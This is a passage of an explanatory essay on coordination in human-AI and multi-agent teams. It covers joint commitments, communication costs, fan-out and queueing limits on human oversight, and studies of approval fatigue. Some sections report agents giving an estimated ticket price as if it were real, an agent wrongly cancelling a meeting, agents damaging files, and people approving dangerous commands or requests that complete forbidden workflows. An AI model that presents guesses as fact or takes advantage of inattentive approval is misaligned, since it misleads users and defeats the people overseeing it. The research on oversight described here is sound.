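SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes in detail a study that Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, ran in autumn 2025 and published in July 2026. The study involved 33 small groups of students. In an 18-minute text chat, each group had to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber, and learned midway that he had ignored weather warnings. In 16 groups, two students worked with an AI teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the persona of a peer. The other 17 groups had three students.

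The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those groups also responded less to one another's contributions, with an average responsiveness score of 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-human groups. They reported a weaker sense of belonging and less equal influence, and they felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation. The difference was there from the start and didn't grow during the session.

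Pooling depends on people responding to what others tell them, so this could make a student's private fact easier to miss. The study didn't test that, because the task wasn't a hidden profile. In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) also points out that the study had no strong measure of decision quality and that the groups with an AI had one fewer human. The researchers limited the AI's replies to 50 tokens, roughly 40 words, which may partly explain why it sent so many thin messages. A stronger agent with a quieter role might have a different effect.

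Other evidence suggests that the influence on people isn't limited to this setup. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed how people spoke to one another, what they paid attention to and how close they felt. Such effects needn't all be harmful. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study, participants' views of their team's collaboration improved even though they rated the AI teammate low on helpfulness.

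An agent can also help people speak up. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams with an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that used the agent as a source of knowledge produced more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Imel and colleagues report that a language model acting as facilitator got members of human groups to share more information but did not improve the groups' final decisions.

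### Knowing whom to ask

A group doesn't need every member to know everything if members know who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this a transactive memory system. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) describes its three processes, in which members learn what each of the others knows, remember this, and use it to get information from the right person.

Chu and Shen show how much a specific question can reduce the communication agents need. One agent knows a machine's error code, and another has a manual with a yes-or-no instruction for each code. If the manual has 1,024 entries and its holder doesn't know the code, a reliable one-way message has to carry on the order of 1,000 bits. If the first agent sends the code, the question takes 10 bits and the answer takes one.

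In tests with shorter manuals and messages of at most 64 tokens, two Qwen models got all 100 cases right by asking first. They got 74 right when the messages instead contained as many manual entries as would fit. Asking helps only if the question includes the necessary information, and a third model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. Even after receiving a complete 1,024-entry manual in a compact encoding, one of the Qwen models answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 when it had more room to reason.

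Designers are now building directories of this kind into agent systems. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) stores a profile of what each agent can do and a record of which teams have worked well on which tasks, and uses both to assign roles. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a protocol for use within organisations. Each person's agent would keep traces of that person's work, such as the reasons for a decision, and other people's agents could query it. People could then draw on the knowledge of colleagues they have never met. At the relief centre, the medic's agent could answer questions about the insulin after she has gone home, but only from what she had recorded while working with the agent.

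A directory is less useful in a hidden-profile task, because nobody knows there is a question to ask. Tracking what others believe might help. *BASIS* (2026) tries this on HiddenBench by telling agents, before each message, to consider what evidence the others may have or lack and what they may believe. In the evacuation case, A might then ask whether anyone expects the river to rise.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) builds belief tracking into the agents' training instead. Each agent carries a compact summary of the situation from turn to turn. During training, it also has to predict hidden facts about the task and its partner's actions, and the software checks these predictions against what happened. After training, each agent updates its summary using only what it has seen and been told. With other language models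 as partners, agents trained this way did better at playing Minecraft, searching the web and using tools than agents trained without the beliefs, especially in tasks that took many turns.

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* notes that researchers haven't yet shown how a system for remembering who knows what works in practice between people and generative AI, or whether the theory needs to change. Such a system is likely to have difficulty keeping track of what agents know, because a person's expertise usually stays the same from month to month, while an agent's knowledge depends on which documents and tools it can reach that day.

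## Keeping and revising a joint plan

Once the members of a group have pooled what they know, they need a plan that holds up when conditions change, and matching intentions are not enough to provide one. On day two at the relief centre, a county truck is due to bring care-home residents to the landing place at three o'clock, where the charity's boat will collect them. The routing agent, which directs the truck, and the charity's agent each intend to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. At half past two the boat's engine fails. The charity's agent can no longer make the transfer, so it sensibly drops the goal. Nothing in its intention requires it to tell the county, so it doesn't, and the residents end up waiting by the river.

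Levesque, Cohen and Nunes make this argument in *On Acting Together* (1990), using a two-car convoy like Klein and colleagues'. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he can speed off, and a follower who now knows his way home can pull over to enjoy the scenery. The convoy is fragile even if neither happens. If the follower stops because of car trouble, the leader may think the follower has recognised the way and drive on. A follower who expects that misunderstanding might be afraid to stop.

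### A duty to tell the others

The solution that Levesque and colleagues propose is a joint commitment, a shared goal that members may not drop silently. Two members are jointly committed to a result p if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each holds p as a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that p is true, that it can never be true or that the reason for it has gone.

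Mutual belief has the same endless structure as common knowledge, except that it may be false. A member has p as a weak goal if it still wants p, or if it has privately found out that p is true or impossible and wants that to be mutually believed. (Later versions of the theory add the case where p has become irrelevant.) So when the engine fails, the charity's agent stops trying to make the transfer and takes on the goal of telling the county.

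A member who privately discovers that p is impossible can't go on pursuing it, so the definition can't simply require both members to keep wanting p until they mutually believe that it is done or impossible. It also can't let members leave as soon as they stop mutually believing that p is achievable, because then any doubt about the other member would end the agreement.

Under a joint commitment, the routing agent can't abandon the transfer just because it suspects the charity's agent has. It has to continue until it learns the status of the transfer itself. This requirement is reasonable only because the routing agent can count on the other agent to tell it if the effort has become pointless. Levesque and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables, which one side can show to the other.

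The theory assumes that members can always establish mutual belief eventually. Halpern and Moses's example of the generals shows that this assumption fails when messages can get lost. In a note, Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as a solution. If the two agents agree in advance that the transfer lapses at four o'clock, both know when they are free to make other plans, even if the radio has stopped working.

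### Plans with gaps in them

Joint commitments explain how a shared goal ends, but a group also has to divide up the work. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) use the term SharedPlan for the beliefs and intentions that members need to do this. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together.

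They need to agree on a recipe, which here means a set of steps for the whole dinner. Each must intend that the dinner gets made and that the other succeeds with their part. They also need a plan for each step, which may belong to one of them or to both.

Intending that a partner succeed is different from intending to do something oneself. Kate isn't cooking the lasagna, but she intends that Dan succeed, so she has a reason to check whether he needs the large pan before she uses it. She doesn't need to know how he makes the sauce, but both of them need to know the details of the dessert.

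Any part of the plan can be incomplete. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or nobody may have agreed to whip the cream. Grosz and Kraus treat this as normal, because people's beliefs can be wrong and the world can change while they are planning. At the relief centre, "evacuate the care home by boat" can therefore be a real joint plan before anyone has assigned the seats. The members have to agree on the next step and intend that somebody take on each open task, which gives them a reason to volunteer or to ask someone else.

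Members can also contract out a step of the plan. A couple renovating a house may hire someone to redo the floors, and that person doesn't have to care whether the kitchen gets finished. If the charity is only a contractor, the county shouldn't expect the charity's agent to look out for problems elsewhere in the evacuation.

### When a message is worth sending

Agents with a duty to establish mutual belief must still decide when to send a message. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) compares two approaches. In Jennings's 1995 system, agents report as soon as they believe the goal has been achieved. STEAM, a teamwork program, first compares the drawbacks of sending a message with those of staying silent.

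In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe explains that STEAM grew out of failures with simulated helicopter pilots in 1995 and 1996. These software pilots followed coordination rules that programmers had written for particular situations. In one run, the commander flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM uses about 300 general rules instead. A leader normally asks everyone to commit before a team action starts, and no agent may end the action without updating the team.

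Suppose an agent learns something that ends a team action. Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know, Cmt the cost to the team if they act without knowing, and Cc the cost of telling them. If finishing the action properly is worth B, staying silent is worth B − τ × Cmt on average and telling is worth B − Cc. The agent should therefore send the message only if

τ × Cmt > Cc

Suppose the routing agent at the relief centre has a report that the east bridge is closed. A message to the group would interrupt the dispatcher and the medic for two minutes each. The supplies agent would read it almost instantly, so the team would lose four minutes in total.

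| Situation | Chance the others don't know | Minutes lost if they don't | Expected loss from silence | Send the message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closes, and the report went only to the routing agent | 60% | 90 | 54 minutes | Yes |
| The bridge closes, and everyone was listening when the radio announced it | 3% | 90 | 2.7 minutes | No |
| One truck takes a short detour | 100% | 2 | 2 minutes | No |

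With 90 minutes at stake, the message is worth sending unless the routing agent is about 96% sure that the others already know. The detour isn't worth interrupting two people for, though the routing agent could tell the supplies agent in almost no time.

The agent may also be unsure whether the event matters. Tambe adds δ, the probability that it really does end the action, and Cn, the nuisance caused by a false alarm. The condition becomes

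δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

Suppose a driver reports water on the bridge, and the routing agent estimates a 30% chance that the road is impassable. If a false announcement would waste 20 minutes of reloading, the left side is 0.3 × 0.6 × 90 = 16.2 minutes and the right side is 4 + 0.7 × 20 = 18, so the agent shouldn't announce a closure. For this case, STEAM has another kind of message that only warns of a threat. If the warning "the bridge may close" prevents half of the expected loss and doesn't cause anyone to reload a truck, it saves 8.1 minutes and uses four. With these figures, announcing a closure is better than warning of one when the chance that the road is impassable is above about 43%.

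Tambe compared STEAM with a team that always communicated and one that rarely did. The team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM to do the same job, and with more than six or seven agents the simulation could no longer keep up with real time. The team that rarely communicated got stuck on the way to its battle position. In a transport mission it did fine with only one or two messages, but it performed badly when the researchers made the transport helicopters arrive late. A team can easily mistake this kind of luck for good coordination, because silence does no harm while everything goes as expected.

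STEAM works with rough values (low, medium and high), and the designers supply the costs. To estimate τ, it assumes that teammates in the same place can see the same things. That is reasonable for identical simulated pilots but not for a medic and a routing agent in the same sports hall. STEAM also has no way to negotiate, so if a member disagrees with the leader about what to do next, the leader's choice stands.

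### Reassigning work after the plan fails

To revise a plan, members have to recognise which failures matter. STEAM records how each role contributes to a team action. The three o'clock transfer fails if either the truck or the boat fails, because it needs both. If two boats could each do the job, losing one isn't critical. When a critical role fails, agents look for a member with the right abilities and rule out anyone whose current job is just as critical. The replacement announces its new role to the team and drops its old duties. If the helicopters had used this method, the others would at least have gone home after losing the scout. If the orders had not named a scout, another subteam could have volunteered.

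When several members could take over, the group needs a way to choose. In the contract net, which Reid Smith introduced in 1980, a manager announces a task and its requirements, members who can do it bid, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. Bidders supply information about their own abilities and workload, so the manager doesn't need an up-to-date list for everyone. This suits an open group because newcomers can bid as soon as they join.

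Suppose the charity's boat has failed and the dispatcher asks who can take six residents across the river. The routing agent offers a truck over the north bridge in 35 minutes, and the charity's agent offers its second boat in 50. The truck is faster, so it gets the job. Ten minutes into the journey the north road floods, and the truck now needs another 80 minutes. The boat is still available, but the residents would first have to be driven 15 minutes back to the landing place. Switching would therefore take 65 minutes and save 15. If the truck had gone further and the return took 40 minutes, it would be better to continue.

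The basic contract net allows progress reports and cancellations, but it doesn't automatically reopen the bidding when the assumptions behind the winning bid prove wrong. The dispatcher can only make the comparison if the routing agent reports the delay, so an award should carry the same duty to tell as a joint commitment. Stating conditions in bids, such as "35 minutes if the north road is open", would help because anyone who hears about the flood would know that the award should be reconsidered. Some later versions let either side withdraw for an agreed penalty, which discourages members from switching over every small improvement.

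In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose giving much of this work to a manager agent. It would break a goal into a network of tasks, assign them to people and AI agents, monitor progress and adapt when conditions change. They present this as a research challenge rather than a finished system.

### How current agents handle work that depends on others

The models behind today's agents are far more capable than the helicopter pilots, but they still have trouble when one agent's work depends on another's. One of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments involved an easier case, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. This was easier because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and began to specialise. Agents built on Mythos Preview found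 266 flaws together, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the code that both covered, the two methods were about equally efficient.

Building a game is different because the parts have to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to spend 12 hours creating a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. No people took part. The researchers measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version and how much they worked on files that other agents had also written.

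| Model | Merging | Sharing files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Left most changes unmerged in large groups | Worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Merged most changes | Mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Merged most changes | Shared files to a fairly high degree |

With 80 agents, the groups built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, and abandoned many after running into conflicts. Dividing up the files, as people do, is a sensible way to avoid this, but it only works if someone has decided how the files will connect. Each new connection also gives the agents another reason to edit one another's work.

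The researchers also tried telling the agents which kinds of team to form, such as programmers, artists and playtesters, or naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Sonnet 5 coordinated better but still didn't produce a good game, so merging work is a measure of coordination but not of quality.

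*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that have a clear right result and in which some agents need what others produce. It puts 3 to 20 agents with different skills, belongings and starting places in an online role-playing world for 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, ten agents have to make weapons. The miners dig up ore and coal, the smelter turns them into iron bars, and the smiths need the bars before they can start. The agents can't see one another's observations or plans and have to coordinate by chat.

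Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%), GPT-5 Mini (36%) and DeepSeek R1-70B (20%). These models are smaller or older, so stronger ones might do much better. The researchers then varied how Gemini 3 Flash agents could work together.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plan written by people, no messages | 17.6% |
| No plan and no messages | 22.9% |
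| One agent with all the roles and belongings | 28.6% |
| Separate agents that can chat | 52.0% |
| The same, with one agent that sees every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

The human-written plan didn't help agents that couldn't talk. Shu and colleagues suggest that it left them waiting for steps a teammate hadn't finished, with no way to check on progress or change the plan. Agents with no plan acted on what they saw. The percentages appear to correspond to 6 successes in 34 tasks with the plan and 8 in 35 without it, too small a difference to show that the plan hurt. Agents that could chat did much better than both groups, which fits the idea in SharedPlans that members must be able to revise a plan as they go. The coordinating agent's advantage was found in a setting where every agent had the same goal, which wouldn't be the case if the agents had different users.

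More messages didn't mean better results. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 per task and came third, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11. DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest and usually didn't speak until the fifth round, three or four rounds after the others had started coordinating. Of Gemini 3 Flash's communication errors, the largest group (23 of about 61) were stale or redundant messages. For example, one agent asked whether the wizard had the sticks yet when the wizard had already made them into a staff. In STEAM's terms, these agents had misjudged τ, the chance that a message would tell the others something new.

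Shu and colleagues also traced which actions contributed to each success. They report that an average of 32% did for the best model, counting every failed task as zero. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed, about 61% of the actions contributed, so the average overstates how much effort a successful team wasted.

### Matching the team to the task

Organisation may still matter even though a fixed plan or a chief executive did not help. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would study how to organise and oversee agents. They take many of their ideas from research on human organisations and test which apply to agents.

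The main test used GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Agents working independently solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a team with a phased organisation solved 18 (78%). The exact percentages are uncertain with so few problems, but solving ten more than the independent agents did, with the same model, is a large gain.

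The phases address a conflict between sharing ideas and keeping them varied. Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, and stay with it even if it is unproductive. Their system instead explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. Similarly, the remedy for hidden-profile tasks has every member give evidence against the leading option before the group votes, so that early agreement doesn't end the search.

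A second test, on the ProgramLab benchmark, compared ten agents in a single group with the same ten split into separate teams. Neither structure was better for every task, but choosing the better one raised scores by up to 13 points. The underlying idea, which management researchers call contingency theory, is that the best way to organise depends on the work. It appears to hold for human teams too. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports research suggesting that the task can explain decades of conflicting findings about when teams do better than people working alone. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* similarly disputes the common assumption that adding agents always helps.

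In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to have to design how agents are organised, at least for a while, but now thinks he was wrong because AI can learn to organise work too. The game-building results partly support him, because a newer model improved coordination and the researchers' role prompts didn't. The mathematics results are evidence against his view, since a better organisation more than doubled what one model could solve. The results may differ because dividing the work into phases changes who sees what and when they check it, whereas telling agents they have a chief executive doesn't. A future model might choose such phases for itself, but somebody would still have to decide which goals the work should serve.

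### What changes when people join the team

None of the agent experiments in this section had human team members, and some of the findings depend on things that only software can do. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents can be copied, replayed and returned to an earlier state, so a group of agents can follow three lines of proof and discard two. The dispatcher can't send the same boat to three landing places and keep the best result, so she has to choose a plan earlier and with less information.

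Agents are also more alike than people. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. A fifth agent built on the same model may add little independent judgment, while a boat driver who has worked on the river for 20 years could see a problem that all the agents have missed. A structure meant mainly to make similar agents explore different ideas might be less useful in a group that includes people.

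Humans and agents differ most in how much effort communication takes. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes agents about as much effort as acting on it, while human organisations may spend a long time in meetings before they start work. Agents can absorb a volume of updates that would overwhelm the medic. The comparison in STEAM still applies, but a mixed group needs a separate Cc for each recipient, and a person's Cc has to include lost concentration as well as reading time. Agents could then exchange every small change among themselves and interrupt a person only for changes that affect that person's part of the plan.

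Some evidence that this works for people comes from a laboratory study by Ofra Amir and colleagues, described by Gal and Grosz. An algorithm learned which team members' work affected whose and used this to choose what to tell each person. Participants were more productive and felt less overloaded than with standard ways of sharing information. The study predates today's agents, but its result depends on limited human attention, which hasn't changed.

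The duty to tell others before dropping a shared goal probably carries over best to teams of people and agents, because the argument for it depends on members having different information, whether they are people or software. It is much less clear how people respond when a group of agents keeps revising the plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves to future work the study of workplaces where people and agents delegate to each other, and calls it an open question whether managing agents like human workers is the best approach. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for field studies of when workers trust or override groups of agents, and whom they hold responsible after an agent makes a mistake.

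## How many agents a person can direct, and when control should pass

Whether a message is worth a person's attention also depends on who else needs that attention. While the dispatcher answers the routing agent, she can't answer the supplies agent, so each question delays the others. The county can start another agent in seconds, but the dispatcher's attention limits how many she can usefully direct.

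### The fan-out model

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of this limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run:

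fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the dispatcher 4 minutes. In those 30 minutes she can deal with 7.5 other agents on average, so the fan-out is 8.5.

The formula assumes that the agents are alike, that they need her one after another, and that she can switch between them instantly. It also assumes enough separate work for all of them, and ten boats may not have that if they must share one landing place. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They also warn against pursuing long neglect times for their own sake. A slow robot can go unattended for longer, but it may get less done. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more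 accurate than the usual ones.

With language-model agents, the two times also depend on each other, because an agent that works unattended for longer leaves more to check. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at the slowest writing speed and the fastest reading speed, a person needs 105 minutes to read what an agent writes in 30. Someone who read all of it would have a fan-out of about 1.3. Anyone who directs eight agents must be leaving most of the code unread or relying on something else to check it.

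Change shortens neglect time. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot crosses a field in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, so it stops sooner if the trees and rocks are closer together. In a flood, the routing agent's plans might last 15 minutes instead of 30, and each decision might take 6 minutes instead of 4 because the dispatcher first has to find out what has changed. Her fan-out would then drop from 8.5 to 3.5 when the centre is busiest.

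### Waiting for a decision

The fan-out formula leaves out the time agents spend waiting when several need a decision at once. Suppose that each agent asks for a decision every 30 minutes on average, at random times, and that answers vary in length but take 4 minutes on average. With n agents, λ = n/30 requests arrive per minute, and the dispatcher can answer μ = 1/4 per minute. A standard queueing model gives the average wait before she starts on a question:

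average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

With five agents, the wait for the person directing them is 8 minutes. With six it is about 16 minutes, and with seven about 56. The seventh agent raises the share of time she is busy only from 80% to 93%, but leaves her very little slack to catch up after several requests arrive together. With eight, requests arrive faster than she can answer them, so the queue keeps growing.

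This is a simplification because it assumes that agents keep asking questions at the same rate while they wait. That is roughly right if they keep working on other things and run into new questions. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the average wait is only about 4 minutes with six agents and 5 with seven. The queue can't grow forever, but more of the agents are idle. With twelve agents, about seven are working at any moment, and adding more could never raise that average above 7.5.

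Assuming that requests arrive at random is also optimistic in a changing environment. If the east bridge closes and all seven agents ask what to do at once, the last one waits about 24 minutes, even if the dispatcher has nothing else to do.

The same model shows how much other arrangements could help.

| What changes, with seven agents that keep asking | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 minutes |
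| The dispatcher answers questions in pairs, taking 6 minutes per pair instead of 8 | 12 minutes |
| Agents settle a random quarter of the questions themselves | 9 minutes |
| Agents settle the quickest quarter, which took her 1 minute each | 35 minutes |
| The medic takes over the decisions for two of the agents | 8 minutes for the other five |

Batching works when questions share background that the person directing the agents then has to read only once, though the first question must wait for the second. Groth, for example, gets one morning digest of everything that needs a decision from him. Letting agents decide for themselves below a threshold may help less than expected, because they will probably keep the easy questions and leave the director the harder ones, which take 5 minutes each on average. Giving the medic authority over some decisions avoids this problem if the medic has the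 time and knowledge to make them.

The dispatcher can also shorten the queue by reading less. If she spent 3 minutes on each answer instead of 4, the average wait would fall from 56 minutes to 7. A long queue therefore pressures her to approve things without checking them properly.

An agent that lacks information doesn't always have to ask a person for it. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person and can search records, ask the person a question or continue other parts of their work. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

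An agent with plenty of other work may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while the person answers. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it first. Wang and colleagues prove that ranking agents by scores calculated separately for each one cannot always put their questions in the best order, because that order depends on all the tasks. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were 18% to 31% lower on average than those of three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it leaves out the danger of hurried approval.

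### Who decides if nobody answers

Adjustable autonomy means that control over a decision can pass between an agent and a person as the situation changes. Under mixed initiative, either can start the transfer. For example, the web agent Magentic-UI asks its user before taking irreversible steps, and the user can edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has instead of letting its abilities determine it.

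A fixed approval point is the simplest arrangement. The supplies agent might always ask before it releases medicine. Another option is a confidence threshold, with the agent asking whenever it is less than, say, 90% sure. But confidence alone doesn't indicate what is at stake. An agent that is 60% sure which of two similar detours is faster can just pick one, while an agent that is 95% sure it may delete a patient list should still ask. Asking is worthwhile when

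(agent's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of interrupting + cost of waiting

Suppose the routing agent must decide whether to take trucks off food deliveries and send them to the care home. The agent would be wrong 20% of the time and the dispatcher 5%, and a mistake loses 60 minutes. Asking her therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes. If interrupting her loses 2 minutes, and the trucks are still loading so waiting won't delay them, the agent should ask. If a mistake lost only 10 minutes, asking would save just 1.5 minutes on average, so the agent should decide for itself.

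However, the dispatcher may not reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system that gave members of the researchers' group personal agents to reschedule meetings and find presenters. The agents used the same STEAM teamwork rules as the simulated helicopter pilots. At first, an agent that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, leaving colleagues sitting in a meeting room. The researchers then had agents make the decision themselves after five minutes without an answer. One agent reached its time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

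Their solution was to plan the whole sequence in advance. A transfer-of-control strategy specifies who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens next if they don't make it. For example, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time, such as postponing a meeting, though this inconveniences the others somewhat.

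Suppose the trucks take ten minutes to load, and each minute of waiting after that loses one minute. The dispatcher has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes. If she doesn't, her answer takes another 20 minutes on average. Postponing departure by ten minutes loses 3 minutes in total, and half of her late answers arrive in that time.

| Plan | Expected loss if a mistake costs 60 minutes | Expected loss if a mistake costs 600 minutes |
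|---|---|---|
| The agent decides immediately | 12 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 11 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Ask, then decide after ten minutes | 7.7 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Ask, postpone once, then decide | 7.3 minutes | 46 minutes |

For the smaller mistake, asking with a time limit is much better than either deciding immediately or waiting indefinitely, and postponing once is slightly better still. For the larger one, the agent should wait. A time limit is therefore useful only if the group can tolerate what happens when it expires. (If the agent does postpone, its duty to notify teammates applies here too.)

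Scerri and colleagues had the agents choose among such strategies by calculating the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. The agents made thousands of these decisions over several months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible. But some users wanted a guarantee that the agents would pass certain decisions to them, so the researchers added constraints that the calculation could not override.

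### What people miss

Recent studies suggest that most people direct fewer agents than the fan-out example would allow. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at their own research organisation. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the sessions a burden. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response.

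The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log of each session and shows when an agent needs attention. In an experiment, 16 developers each worked on two small projects of six tasks, one with the tool and one without it, for up to 20 minutes per project. With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2, and the most agents they ran at once averaged 3.3 instead of 2.3. On seven-point scales, the effort of tracking agents fell from 4.6 to 2.8, and the sense of switching between sessions without making progress fell from 3.8 to 2.3.

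But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. They also didn't have to review or merge the code, which would probably take much of their attention in real work. The experiment shows that a better display can help people keep track of more agents, but not that they can check the work of more agents.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people had trouble checking agents' results. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three Magentic-UI tasks at the same time. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants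 noticed. The study had no condition with one task at a time, so it can't show how many of these errors came from divided attention.

A later version of the interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people reviewing finished tasks found errors faster with this version but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an intermediate study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

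People may also stop reading approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled test, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers blocked a clearly dangerous command that had replaced one of their requests. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

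The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was testing a feature it sells. But those limitations alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Two other papers support the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear.

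Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. New users of Claude Code automatically approve all actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They may have learned what to look for. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

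### Better requests take longer to answer

A harmless-looking request can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, but the file contains full invoice records. To notice the violation, the user has to connect the request with the original instruction and an earlier step.

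The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 44 |
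| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 43 |

Compared with a short description, the last format more than halved the share of unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. People still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts better may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two formats could have been zero.

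These volunteers each reviewed one request at a time. Someone directing several agents would have to spend the extra seconds on every request, and doubling the interaction time nearly halves a large fan-out. The dispatcher therefore has time for careful requests only if there are few of them.

### Fewer interruptions or firm checkpoints

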